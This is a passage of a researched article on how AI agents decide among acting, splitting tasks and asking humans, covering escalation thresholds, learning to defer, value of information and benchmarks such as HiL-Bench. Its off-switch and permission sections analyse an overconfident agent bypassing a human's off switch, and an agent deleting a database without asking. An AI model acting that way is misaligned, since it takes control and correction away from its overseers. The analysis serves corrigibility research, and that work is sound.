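None of these judgements guarantees that an agent will stop splitting. TaReD's rule requires at least two subtasks per split, but an agent could split "fix the settings bug" into "read the code" and "fix the settings bug", then keep splitting the second subtask the same way.

An agent can't keep splitting tasks forever if every task has a size that is a whole number no lower than zero, each subtask is smaller than its parent, and tasks of size zero can't be split. A task of size 7 can then have at most seven levels below it. In Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game, each item's crafting depth could serve as its size. The agent can look up this number, which is 0 for raw materials and always lower for an ingredient than for the item made from it. But the software didn't force the agent to delegate only ingredients, so the guarantee that splitting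 would end still came from the limit on recursion depth.

For a long document, page count can serve as the size, provided each subagent receives fewer pages than its parent. Most coding and research tasks have no obvious equivalent, because nobody can say beforehand whether "find the cause" is smaller than "fix the bug".

A depth limit works without a size measure, but it isn't enough alone, because an agent at any level could still start subagents or revise a failed plan endlessly. Each agent also needs a limit on how many steps it takes and how many subagents it starts. Mao and colleagues limited each run to 100 steps and ten minutes.

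A shared budget limits depth, width and repetition together. Suppose the root has a million tokens, every agent must have at least 50,000 for its own work, and whatever a parent gives its subagents comes out of its own supply. The tree can then have at most 20 agents, whatever its shape. The remaining budget is a size measure that falls at every split. Like the other limits, a budget guarantees only that the agents stop, so a piece may still be too hard when there are no tokens left to split it.

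### Why "small enough" goes out of date

A designer could instead fix the size of a piece, for example by telling agents to split anything that would take a skilled person more than an hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures something close to this, a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer software tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

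At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend continues, an agent that needed one-hour pieces this year could handle ten-hour pieces next year with the same chance of success. The old rule would still cut each of those into ten, adding nine needless handoffs. The horizon can also jump suddenly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that estimates rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

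A piece that has to be right should be shorter than the model's 50% horizon. METR (2026) warns that this horizon doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 98% on pieces of about 47 minutes, and a model with a one-hour horizon would reach it on pieces of under two minutes. Under the same assumption, if the first model split a 27-hour task into one-hour pieces, the chance that all of them succeeded would still be 50%, the same as for the undivided task. Smaller pieces help if someone can check and redo each one, or if errors become more frequent as the context grows.

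The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but increased steadily beyond that. Splitting a half-hour task into three-minute ones may therefore add handoffs without making the work much easier.

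The trend in time horizons is more certain than their absolute values. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62. A designer who wants a fixed piece size would do better to measure it on the agent's own kind of work and measure it again with each new model. An agent that tries each task before splitting it needs no such update, because a stronger model fails less often and so splits less.

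## When asking a human is worth the cost

An agent that retries a subtask or splits it further still depends on its own ability and on what it can find out for itself. Asking a human adds someone else's ability or knowledge. Whether that is worth the asking cost *c* depends on the success estimate *p*, human reliability *q* and the error loss *L*.

### The escalation threshold

Asking has a lower expected loss than acting when

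*c* + (1 − *q*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*,

and dividing by *L* and rearranging gives

*p* < *q* − *c*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. In the earlier example with 100 subtasks, *q* was 0.95, *c* was 10 and *L* was 100, so the threshold was 85%. That is why the calibrated agent acted at 90% and asked at 50%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold of 1 − *c*/*L*, which is the same formula with *q* = 1. If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 75%. The models tested in the paper behaved as if their thresholds ranged from just over 50% to above 90%. Setting *q* to 1 makes sense in the paper's framework, which defines the right answer as the one the human prefers, but it makes less sense when an agent asks a developer why a program crashes, because the developer may not know.

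| Cost of an error, in questions (*L*/*c*) | Threshold if *q* = 1 | Threshold if *q* = 0.9 | Threshold if *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 75% | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 95% | 85% | 65% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 69% |

As the stakes rise, the confidence level below which the agent should ask approaches *q*, the human's chance of being right, not 100%. An agent with an 80% chance of being right shouldn't hand the decision to someone who is right 70% of the time, however serious an error would be. A second opinion might still help if a disagreement would make the agent check its work.

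### Whose errors count

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the idea of programs that decline uncertain cases to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. It describes the early work as using a constant cost for each rejected case. A constant cost does not depend on how well the person who receives the case will handle it.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that constant with the human's loss on each case and called the result learning to defer. One of their examples is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a form without pigment. A program that defers based only on its own uncertainty will pass those cases to a doctor, who may be even worse at them. If the program gets 60% of them right and the doctor 50%, passing them on lowers accuracy and uses the doctor's time.

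The older method and the newer one are provably equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case, which means *c* + (1 − *q*)*L* is a single constant. If *q* varies, the agent needs a different threshold for each kind of subtask. For example, a developer may be very reliable on what the product should do but much less reliable on a fault in code nobody has opened for years.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a classifier along with a second function that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Their method needs only samples of the expert's decisions. Later researchers extended the approach to several experts and to experts absent from the training data, according to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

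### Asking partway through

Learning-to-defer methods usually make one decision per case, but an agent can ask at any point in its work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice of when to ask as an optimal stopping problem. In its theory, a small model can hand its work to a stronger model, not to a human, so *q* is the stronger model's reliability and *c* is the cost of using it.

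The small model's software keeps a running estimate of the chance of success. At each step it reads a signal, such as how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and updates the estimate based on how common that signal was in past runs that succeeded and in past runs that failed. Suppose the estimate starts at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and the next signal is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones. The odds halve to 3 to 4, so the estimate falls to 43%. A second such signal lowers it to 27%.

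A myopic rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. Finishing alone costs an extra *k* for each remaining step, so at step *t* of *T* the threshold is

*q* − *c*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*k*/*L*.

This threshold is highest at the start, when most of the work is still to be done. The rule leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence.

Suppose *L* is 100, *c* is 15, *q* is 0.9 and the estimate is 50%. The expected loss is 15 + 10 = 25 from handing over now and 50 from finishing alone. One more step adds 1 to the loss and will move the estimate to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. At 90% the small model would finish alone, with an expected loss of 10. At 10% it would hand over, with an expected loss of 25. The average is 17.5, or 18.5 including the step, so waiting is better than handing over now even though 50% is far below the threshold.

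Waiting helps because the choice can change once the evidence arrives. It doesn't raise the estimate on average, since the average of 90% and 10% is still 50%.

Working backwards from the last step gives the best rule. Shaikh proves that this rule has a threshold at every step, assuming the signals are independent of one another once the outcome of the run is fixed. The threshold is *q* − *c*/*L* at the last step, but it can be higher or lower before that. In a 40-step simulation with a low cost per step, it rose only from 2% to 8% during the run and then jumped to 75% at the end. When the cost per step was ten times as high, the threshold was close to 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% near step 37 and then began to rise. Shaikh originally claimed that the threshold never falls, but later withdrew the claim.

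In the simulation with cheap steps, the myopic rule handed over 68% of the tasks, most of them at the first step, and got 93.4% of the final answers right. The optimal rule handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and used less compute. However, a single fixed threshold, tuned in advance, got 95.8% right with the same compute as the optimal rule, so a designer may lose little by skipping the full calculation.

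### What a wrong estimate costs

All these rules depend on *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in *p* raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. An agent with a threshold of 85% that overestimates every *p* by 10 points in effect uses a threshold of 75%. If its true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and *L* is 100, this bias adds an average of 0.5 to the cost of each subtask. A bias of 30 points adds 4.5, nine times as much.

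Shaikh gives a limit that also covers errors that vary from case to case. For an agent that uses the myopic threshold,

avoidable loss per decision ≤ *L* × average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate the evidence allows.

The overconfident agent in the earlier example stated 95% for every subtask, when the true chances were 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest. The average gap is 25 points, so the limit is 25 per subtask. The agent actually lost 17.5 more per subtask than the calibrated one.

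Small errors in the agent's estimate of *p* add little loss near the threshold, because acting and asking have similar expected losses there. The large losses come from overconfidence. With the same numbers as before, an agent that believes *p* is 90% when it is really 80% acts and has an expected loss of 20, compared with 15 for asking. If *p* is really 10%, acting has an expected loss of 90, which is 75 more than asking. Underconfidence can add at most 15, the loss from a needless escalation.

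Changing the threshold doesn't fix confident errors, because an agent that can't tell them from its successes can only catch them by asking about the successes too. In another of Shaikh's simulations, 30% of the failing runs produced the same signals as successful ones. The small model then handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

Shaikh recommends judging estimates by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a right result counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. Unlike a check of calibration alone, it also penalises estimates that fail to separate good results from bad ones. In the earlier example, the calibrated agent that separated its subtasks scores 0.17, the agent that gave every subtask 70% scores 0.21, and the overconfident agent scores 0.27. Their total losses rise in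 the same order, from 1,250 to 1,500 to 3,000.

### A small test on real models

Shaikh published three predictions before running any real models. The test used 257 short programming tasks, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as the small model and the 7-billion-parameter version as the stronger one. The results confirmed two of the three predictions.

The first prediction was that handing over partway through would work better than waiting for a complete answer and then deciding. To get about 75% of the tasks right, the early method needed 30% fewer tokens, because it abandoned failing answers when they were on average 29% complete. The second prediction was that the running estimate would get better at separating successes from failures during the run. Given one successful run and one failed run, it ranked the successful one higher 51% of the time near the start and 76% at the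 end. The third prediction was that the advantage of handing over early would shrink as calibration got worse, but Shaikh didn't test this on real models.

The test used a single pair of models and a fixed threshold, so it provides no evidence about the changing thresholds in the theory. It does show how easily a designer could overestimate *q*, because the right value is the one for the tasks that the agent hands over. The stronger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 55.7% of those that the small model had failed, since tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If *c*/*L* is 0.1, using 80.9% gives a threshold of 71%, while using 55.7% gives 46%.

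Shaikh could measure both figures by running the stronger model on every task, but having a human developer do every task would be far too expensive. A human also usually answers one question and lets the agent carry on, rather than taking over the whole job, so *q* depends on the agent's remaining work as well as on the answer.

### Information that only the human has

An agent may ask a human because it doubts its ability, lacks information that only the human has, or has no authority to decide. The escalation threshold is suited to cases where the agent doubts its ability and the human can do the same work more reliably. When the agent lacks information, it has to work out what a particular answer would change.

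In the settings-bug example, the code has two half-built ways of storing settings. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the team wants to keep the first and a 40% chance that it wants the second. If a wrong choice means a loss of 100, picking the first has an expected loss of 40. Asking a question that settles the matter means a loss of 12, which is 28 less. Further reasoning can't replace the question if nothing in the code shows what the team decided.

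Here the threshold leads to the same choice, since 60% is below 1 − 12/100 = 88%. But the threshold can give the wrong answer when one mistake is worse than another. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out some old files, and there is a 60% chance that the user wants them deleted and a 40% chance that the user wants them archived. Deleting files the user wanted to keep is a loss of 200, while archiving files the user wanted deleted is a loss of 15. If the agent archives them, it has only a 40% chance of doing what the user meant, but its expected loss is 0.6 × 15 = 9. Asking loses 12, so it isn't worth doing.

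The general rule is the myopic value of computation, with a question in place of the computation:

value of a question = average expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now − *c*.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply this rule. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, considers several questions with fixed sets of answers, and estimates how each answer would change those probabilities. It then asks the question with the highest value, or acts if none has a positive value. In one test, the model had to identify an animal for a reward of 1 or a disease for a reward of 10. The penalty per question was the same, but the model asked more questions about the disease, continuing for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

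With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01 on the two games together, compared with 3.65 for the best of several methods tuned for that cost. At 0.20 per question it scored −0.96, which is worse than never asking, which scores zero. The model still asked questions that weren't worth their cost, which the rule should have prevented. The rule is only as good as the model's probabilities, which were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

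In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculated the value of each missing fact so they could check whether agents asked about the right ones. They built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vans, in which a simulated human knew facts that were missing from the agent's records. They defined a fact's value as how much even the safest plan risks losing if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true.

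In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best blend unchanged, so asking about it was worthless. The price of maltose did change the best blend. The value of knowing one fact can also depend on which others the agent knows. In a task with two vans, a limit on how long passengers could ride did not affect the best plan for an agent that knew only the records, but it did once the agent knew the other missing facts. A rule that values one question at a time would miss this, just as the myopic rule missed the pair of repairs that helped only when made together.

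The agents were bad at asking questions. When four recent models had to ask for the missing facts, their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

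### Costs that nobody has measured

All these formulas depend on *L* and *c*, which designers rarely know. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju accept that both may be uncertain or depend on the context. Dong, Hu and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question and leave the user's actual mental effort to later research.

Both costs probably vary. *Queue & AI* (2026) measures the cost of a reviewer's time by the delay to other work, so it rises when more work is waiting. The reviewer may also become less reliable under a heavy workload. *L* can depend on how much other work has gone unchecked, because later steps build on earlier errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple model of human review. In the model, reviewing some actions can be the best policy even when the harm from a single error is smaller than the cost of a review, because errors spread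 through unreviewed work. The model is conceptual and includes no estimates from data.

A rough idea of the costs is often enough, though. Rearranging the threshold shows that asking pays when

*L*/*c* > 1/(*q* − *p*).

If *q* is 0.95 and *p* is 0.60, the agent should ask whenever an error costs more than about three times as much as a question. Most designers could judge that without measuring anything. If *p* is 0.90, the error must cost more than 20 times as much, and a designer who knows *L* only to within a factor of ten may not be able to tell whether it does. A threshold chosen without estimating costs still implies a ratio between them. If the human is always right, a threshold of 90% implies that an error costs ten times as much as a question. If a wrong payment would lose $5,000 and a question costs $5, the threshold should be 99.9%.

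### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine that maximises a human's utility has a reason to let that human stop it. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off has a value of 0. A rational human who knows the action's value will block it only when it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action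 could be either good or bad. Waiting is valuable because the human's choice gives the robot information about what the human wants.

This reason to wait depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting in the example is still worth 4.4. But if the robot puts the chance of a good action at 95%, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting only 7.4, so the robot acts. Sometimes that is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. However, a robot that is 95% sure because it is overconfident will bypass a competent adult in the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

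The original result also assumes that asking is free. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that the result can fail when human feedback has a cost. In the example with a rational human, the robot would act without asking if a question cost more than 6.

It can also fail when the agent knows something that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The assistant can see whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

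| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks "shall I run it?" without describing the code, a user with the old system will refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. A user with the new system will agree. The average payoff is 1. Running old code without asking, and asking only about new code, raises the average to 1.75. If the assistant instead tells the user which code it has, the user can choose correctly in all four cases, and the average rises to 2. An agent that asks a human should therefore say what it has found. This matters most when the question comes from deep in an execution tree, because the user has seen none of the work.

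### Acts that need permission

Some acts need a human's permission however sure the agent is. Suppose an agent is about to delete a company's customer database. A wrong deletion would cost $1,000,000, a question costs $10, and the human's answer is right 98% of the time. On cost alone, the agent should ask only if its chance of being right is below about 98%, so an agent that estimates 99% would delete the database without asking. But an overconfident agent could easily estimate 99%, and even if the estimate is accurate, the decision belongs to the company, which may have reasons or obligations that the agent doesn't know about.

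Designers usually handle such acts with a fixed rule that ignores *p*, like the permission rules in Claude Code. In a related argument, Carey (2017, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*) says that an agent that obeys shutdown commands only because it is uncertain may stop obeying them if its designers gave it the wrong beliefs or goals. Carey would rather have obedience depend on much less, such as one verified piece of software.

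*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a similar priority into the agent's goals. It scores deference to humans separately from task success and ranks it strictly higher, so no amount of task success can make up for a failure to defer. Its guarantees also cover agents that start other agents. Because training only approximates the intended scores, the guarantees limit the probability of a violation but don't reduce it to zero.

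A fixed rule needs no estimate of *p*, *L* or *c*, but it does need a way to recognise the acts it covers. Software can intercept a command that deletes a database more easily than it can detect that a friendly email commits the company to a contract. For acts like the email, the agent must still judge whether to ask a human.

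## Choosing between acting, splitting and asking within one task

A task-splitting agent can combine acting, splitting and asking instead of choosing only one. For instance, it can split a task, do most of the pieces itself and ask a human about the one it is least sure of. The best plan is the one with the lowest total expected loss, which is the resources used to carry it out plus the error loss *L* times the chance that the final result is wrong.

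### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, with *L* set to 100. Doing the whole task directly costs 1 and succeeds 80% of the time. Splitting costs 5 and produces four pieces. Three each succeed 99% of the time, the fourth succeeds 91.2% of the time, and merging the results succeeds 98% of the time. If all five steps must succeed, the chance of success is 0.99³ × 0.912 × 0.98, or 86.7%.

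Asking a human about the whole task costs 12, and asking only about the weak piece costs 4. Either way, human reliability *q* is 0.98.

| Plan | Chance of success | Total | Total if the whole-task request costs 20 | Total if *L* is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 80% | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| Split | 86.7% | 18.3 | 18.3 | 7.7 |
| Ask about the whole task | 98% | 14 | 22 | 12.4 |
| Split and ask about the weak piece | 93.2% | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

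With the original numbers, the agent should ask about the whole task. If the human is busier and that request costs 20, asking about the whole task becomes the worst plan, and the agent should split the task and ask only about the weak piece. Splitting helps here partly because it shows where most of the uncertainty is, so the human can answer a narrower question. If *L* is only 20, the agent should act, because its expected error loss is then 4, which is less than the cost of carrying out any other plan.

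The agent should also compare these plans with giving up. If returning the task unfinished meant a loss of 10, giving up would be better than every plan in the first column of totals.

### When one piece is worth a question

Let *R* be the chance that everything else in the task succeeds, including the merge. The final result is right with probability *Rp* if the agent does the piece itself, and *Rq* if it asks. Asking therefore pays when

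*L* × *R* × (*q* − *p*) > *c*.

For the weak piece, *R* is 0.951 and the gain is 100 × 0.951 × 0.068 = 6.5, which is more than the cost of 4. The agent shouldn't ask about the other three pieces, because it is more reliable on them than the human.

If *R* is 1, this is the same as the escalation threshold for a single decision. As *R* falls, a question is worth less, because the result may fail for another reason even if the answer is good. If *R* were 0.5 in the example, asking about the weak piece would gain only 3.4 and would no longer be worthwhile.

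### Twenty pieces at 95%

Separate thresholds can mislead because small risks add up across the leaves of the execution tree. Suppose a task has twenty pieces, each with an estimated 95% chance of success. With *L* at 100, *c* at 4 and *q* at 0.98, the threshold for a single decision is 94%, so no agent asks. But the chance that all twenty pieces are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the expected error loss is 64.

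The rule for one piece doesn't help either. Asking about any one piece would gain only 1.1, because errors in the other nineteen would probably spoil the result anyway. Asking about the whole task on the original terms would bring the total down to 14, but only an agent that sees all twenty estimates can tell that this is necessary. For the whole task to have a 95% chance of success, each piece would need a chance of about 99.7%.

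Judging questions one at a time can also make the agent miss a good plan. If the human were always right and each question cost 2.5, the first question would reduce the expected loss by only 1.9, less than it cost. The last would reduce it by 5, because the other nineteen pieces would already be certain. Asking all twenty would cost 50 and remove the entire expected loss of 64. The myopic rule failed in the same way on the two repairs that helped only when made together.

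Small errors in the estimates also multiply. If each leaf reports a 98% chance of success when the true chance is 95%, the agent at the root will calculate 67% for the whole task instead of 36%.

### If errors are shared or contained

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that any error spoils the result. Anchan and Sen make the same two assumptions in their theory of splitting, but they accept that errors within a run depend on one another.

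Suppose instead that the twenty pieces fail only when the agent has misread the original request, which happens 5% of the time. They then all fail together, so the whole task has a 95% chance of success. One question about the request would protect every piece and gain 3, nearly three times the gain from asking about one piece in the earlier case. An agent that suspects a shared cause should ask about it first.

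The result is different again if an error in one piece doesn't affect the others, as in a batch of twenty separate reports. If each wrong report causes a loss of 5, the expected loss for the batch is also 5. Each agent can then safely use its own threshold, with an *L* of 5. Most software projects are somewhere in between, because tests catch some errors early enough that the only loss is the work of repairing them.

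### Who in the tree should ask

The agent at a leaf knows best what information it lacks, but it usually doesn't know *L*, *R* or everything the user said. The root agent knows more about these but hasn't seen the leaf's work. A sensible division is for the leaf to write the question, the nearest agent above it with the answer to reply, and the root to decide which remaining questions are worth a human's time.

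*Escalation* doesn't always have to go to a person. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent can send a decision to a human, another agent with more authority or an external workflow.

Screening could remove many questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, 53% of the 609 questions that agents asked concerned a requirement the user had already stated. Another 23% were unrelated to any requirement. These agents worked directly for the user. A subagent sees less of the original request, so it may ask even more questions that its parent could answer.

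Some products restrict which agents can ask the user questions. OpenClaw's documentation for its question tool, *ask user*, says that only the main session can use it, and the same is true of Claude Code. By contrast, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that an approval request from a nested agent interrupts the run in the same way as one from the top-level agent.

Anthropic explains that a subagent passes only its final message to its parent, so when only the root can ask a human, a question loses context on the way up. A question from three levels down needs three handoffs to reach the root, and the answer needs three more to return. If each handoff has a 90% chance of keeping the meaning intact, the whole exchange has a 53% chance. In the worked example, this would reduce the gain from asking about the weak piece from 6.5 to 3.4, which is too little to justify asking. This assumes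 a garbled answer has no effect, but it could also do harm.

Agents can avoid much of this loss by passing the question up word for word, along with the possible answers, the evidence found so far and the work that depends on the reply. *PersonaCUABench* describes an agent that asked which year the user meant. The website only had data for 2024, but the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, and all four runs failed. The agent succeeded in a run on the original request, in which it didn't ask. Listing the available years in the question might have prevented the failures.

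### Merging questions

Several leaves often lack the same fact. In the settings-bug example, four subagents might all depend on which of the two half-built ways of storing settings the team wants to keep. Merging their questions into one reduces the total from 4*c* to *c* and gives all four the same answer.

Merging matters even if nobody asks the human. Suppose each of the four subagents guesses separately and has a 60% chance of choosing the right storage method. All four will be right only 13% of the time, and mixed guesses will leave the application with parts that don't fit together. If the parent makes one guess for all of them, the chance that all four are right is 60%.

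Agents can also combine different questions into one interruption. Anthropic's question tool accepts one to four multiple-choice questions per call. In *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), a router collects requests from many small agents and sends them in batches to a stronger model rather than a human. However, delaying a question to fill a batch risks wasted work if agents keep building on a guess in the meantime.

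### Asking before later work depends on a guess

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* how much less an answer helps when it arrives late. They removed information from tasks, then gave it to the agent after a set share of the run, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Missing information | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Never given |
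|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks | What to produce | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Short tool-use tasks | Which data to use | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair | What to produce | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair | Which data to use | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped a great deal at the start and hardly at all by the end. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but even very late answers helped on the code-repair tasks. Each row covers only 18 to 28 pairings of a model with a task, so small differences mean little.

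Late answers also waste work. On a third set of tasks, in a simulated company, Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that an agent took before getting the answer and that a fully informed agent did not take. Their share rose from zero when the answer came at 10% of the run to 21.7% when it came at 90%. This is an upper limit on the waste, because some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

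An agent that asks a human early can sometimes keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one fact. An agent can search existing records for it, ask a human, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Under some conditions, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, while an agent with other work left should ask immediately, because it can do that work while the human answers, whereas searching would delay the work.

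It also helps if the agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In one of their examples, this lowered the expected cost only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, while the chance that the human would have to answer rose from 50% to 75%. Many tools don't allow this. Anthropic's developer toolkit, for example, pauses execution until the user replies, or lets the application save the session and resume it later.

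### Rationing the human's time

When there are more worthwhile questions than the human can answer, the agent can simply rank them by gain per minute. Suppose the human has ten minutes. One question would gain 30 and take all ten minutes, a second would gain 20 in five, and a third would gain 16 in four. The second and third each gain 4 per minute, while the first gains only 3. The human should therefore answer the second and third, for a total gain of 36.

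The root agent can get the same result by assigning a penalty to each minute of the human's time and raising it until the remaining questions fit in the time available. At 3.5 per minute, the longest question has a penalty of 35 and is no longer worth asking, while the other two, with penalties of 17.5 and 14, still are. The penalty then serves as *c* in the rule for one piece, and the root can pass it down the tree so that subagents don't send up questions that nobody will have time to answer.

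Wang and colleagues used an example to prove that no method that scores each question separately always gives the best order for a human to answer them. Task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing fact in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance of finding its missing fact. If these are the only two tasks, the human should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the human can resolve, the human should answer B first while A's agent searches, because a successful search leaves the human free for C.

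The loss from ignoring such effects may be small. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that valued each task as if no other task needed the human did 1.24% worse than the optimum on average. Always asking about the most urgent task, without searching, did 30.9% worse. Wang and colleagues' method, which also counts how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, came within 0.07% of the optimum. Its advantage over the policy that ignores these delays grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks, so the extra calculation helps mainly in large trees. But their agents never act on a guess and every answer is correct, so the results don't cover the choice between asking and acting.

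### When the human may not answer in time

The human may also not reply, so whether to ask depends on how likely a reply is and what the agent will do without one. In the worked example, suppose waiting in vain adds 3 to the loss but uses none of the human's time. If the agent would then do the whole task directly, asking first is better than splitting straight away only if the chance of a reply is above 57%. If it would split the task instead, a 41% chance is enough.

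Long before language models, researchers studied this problem under the name adjustable autonomy, in which an agent hands decisions to people and takes them back as the situation changes. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group in 2000. In an early version, an assistant would ask its user whether to delay a meeting, then wait indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting.

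Their solution was to plan a whole sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then acting. The agent can also take a step, D, that gives the human more time to answer, such as moving the meeting back by fifteen minutes. HDHA means asking, delaying the meeting, asking again and then acting. A coding agent could give the human more time by first doing the work that doesn't depend on the answer, or by making its guess easy to reverse.

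Scerri and colleagues calculate the value of a strategy by averaging over the times at which a reply might come, counting the quality of the decision minus the cost of the wait. They derive two conditions:

- The agent should eventually take the decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own.
- Buying time is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of waiting by more than it costs. In their example, it helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. If the chance is low, the extra time is probably wasted, and if it is high, the agent hardly needs it.

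An agent that asks a human a question doesn't always need a deadline for the reply. If each extra minute of waiting does the same harm, and a reply is always equally likely to come in the next minute, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because the expected remaining wait never changes.

The best strategy also depends on where the user is. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers' model gave a value of 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting at once. These values rely on rough estimates and on a penalty for waiting that grows exponentially, which is why waiting indefinitely has such a low value.

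The assistants with planned strategies monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and the researchers report that the assistants never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. The evidence comes from one group of ten users that included some of the system's developers, and there was no controlled comparison.

Users could also specify situations in which an assistant must not act alone. A coding agent needs the same kind of limit for actions that require permission. If it asks to delete a database and nobody replies, it shouldn't treat the silence as consent. It can wait, work on something else or give up on that subtask.

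## What agents do when they are able to ask

Researchers usually test whether agents ask a human at the right times by taking a task that agents can already do, removing some of the information and giving the agent a tool for asking questions. HiL-Bench, the source of the "quick pit stops" example, works this way.

### How HiL-Bench works

Trinh and colleagues published HiL-Bench in April 2026. It has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, and specialists planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 gaps in total. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing. In 36%, the request can reasonably be read in several ways, as with the phrase "early days of the platform". In the other 22%, two instructions conflict, as when a question about northern California names schools in the south. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching the files or guessing a common default.

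Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that depended on the missing information. The models they used for checking could pass no more than 5% of the time without a way to ask, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all of that information in advance.

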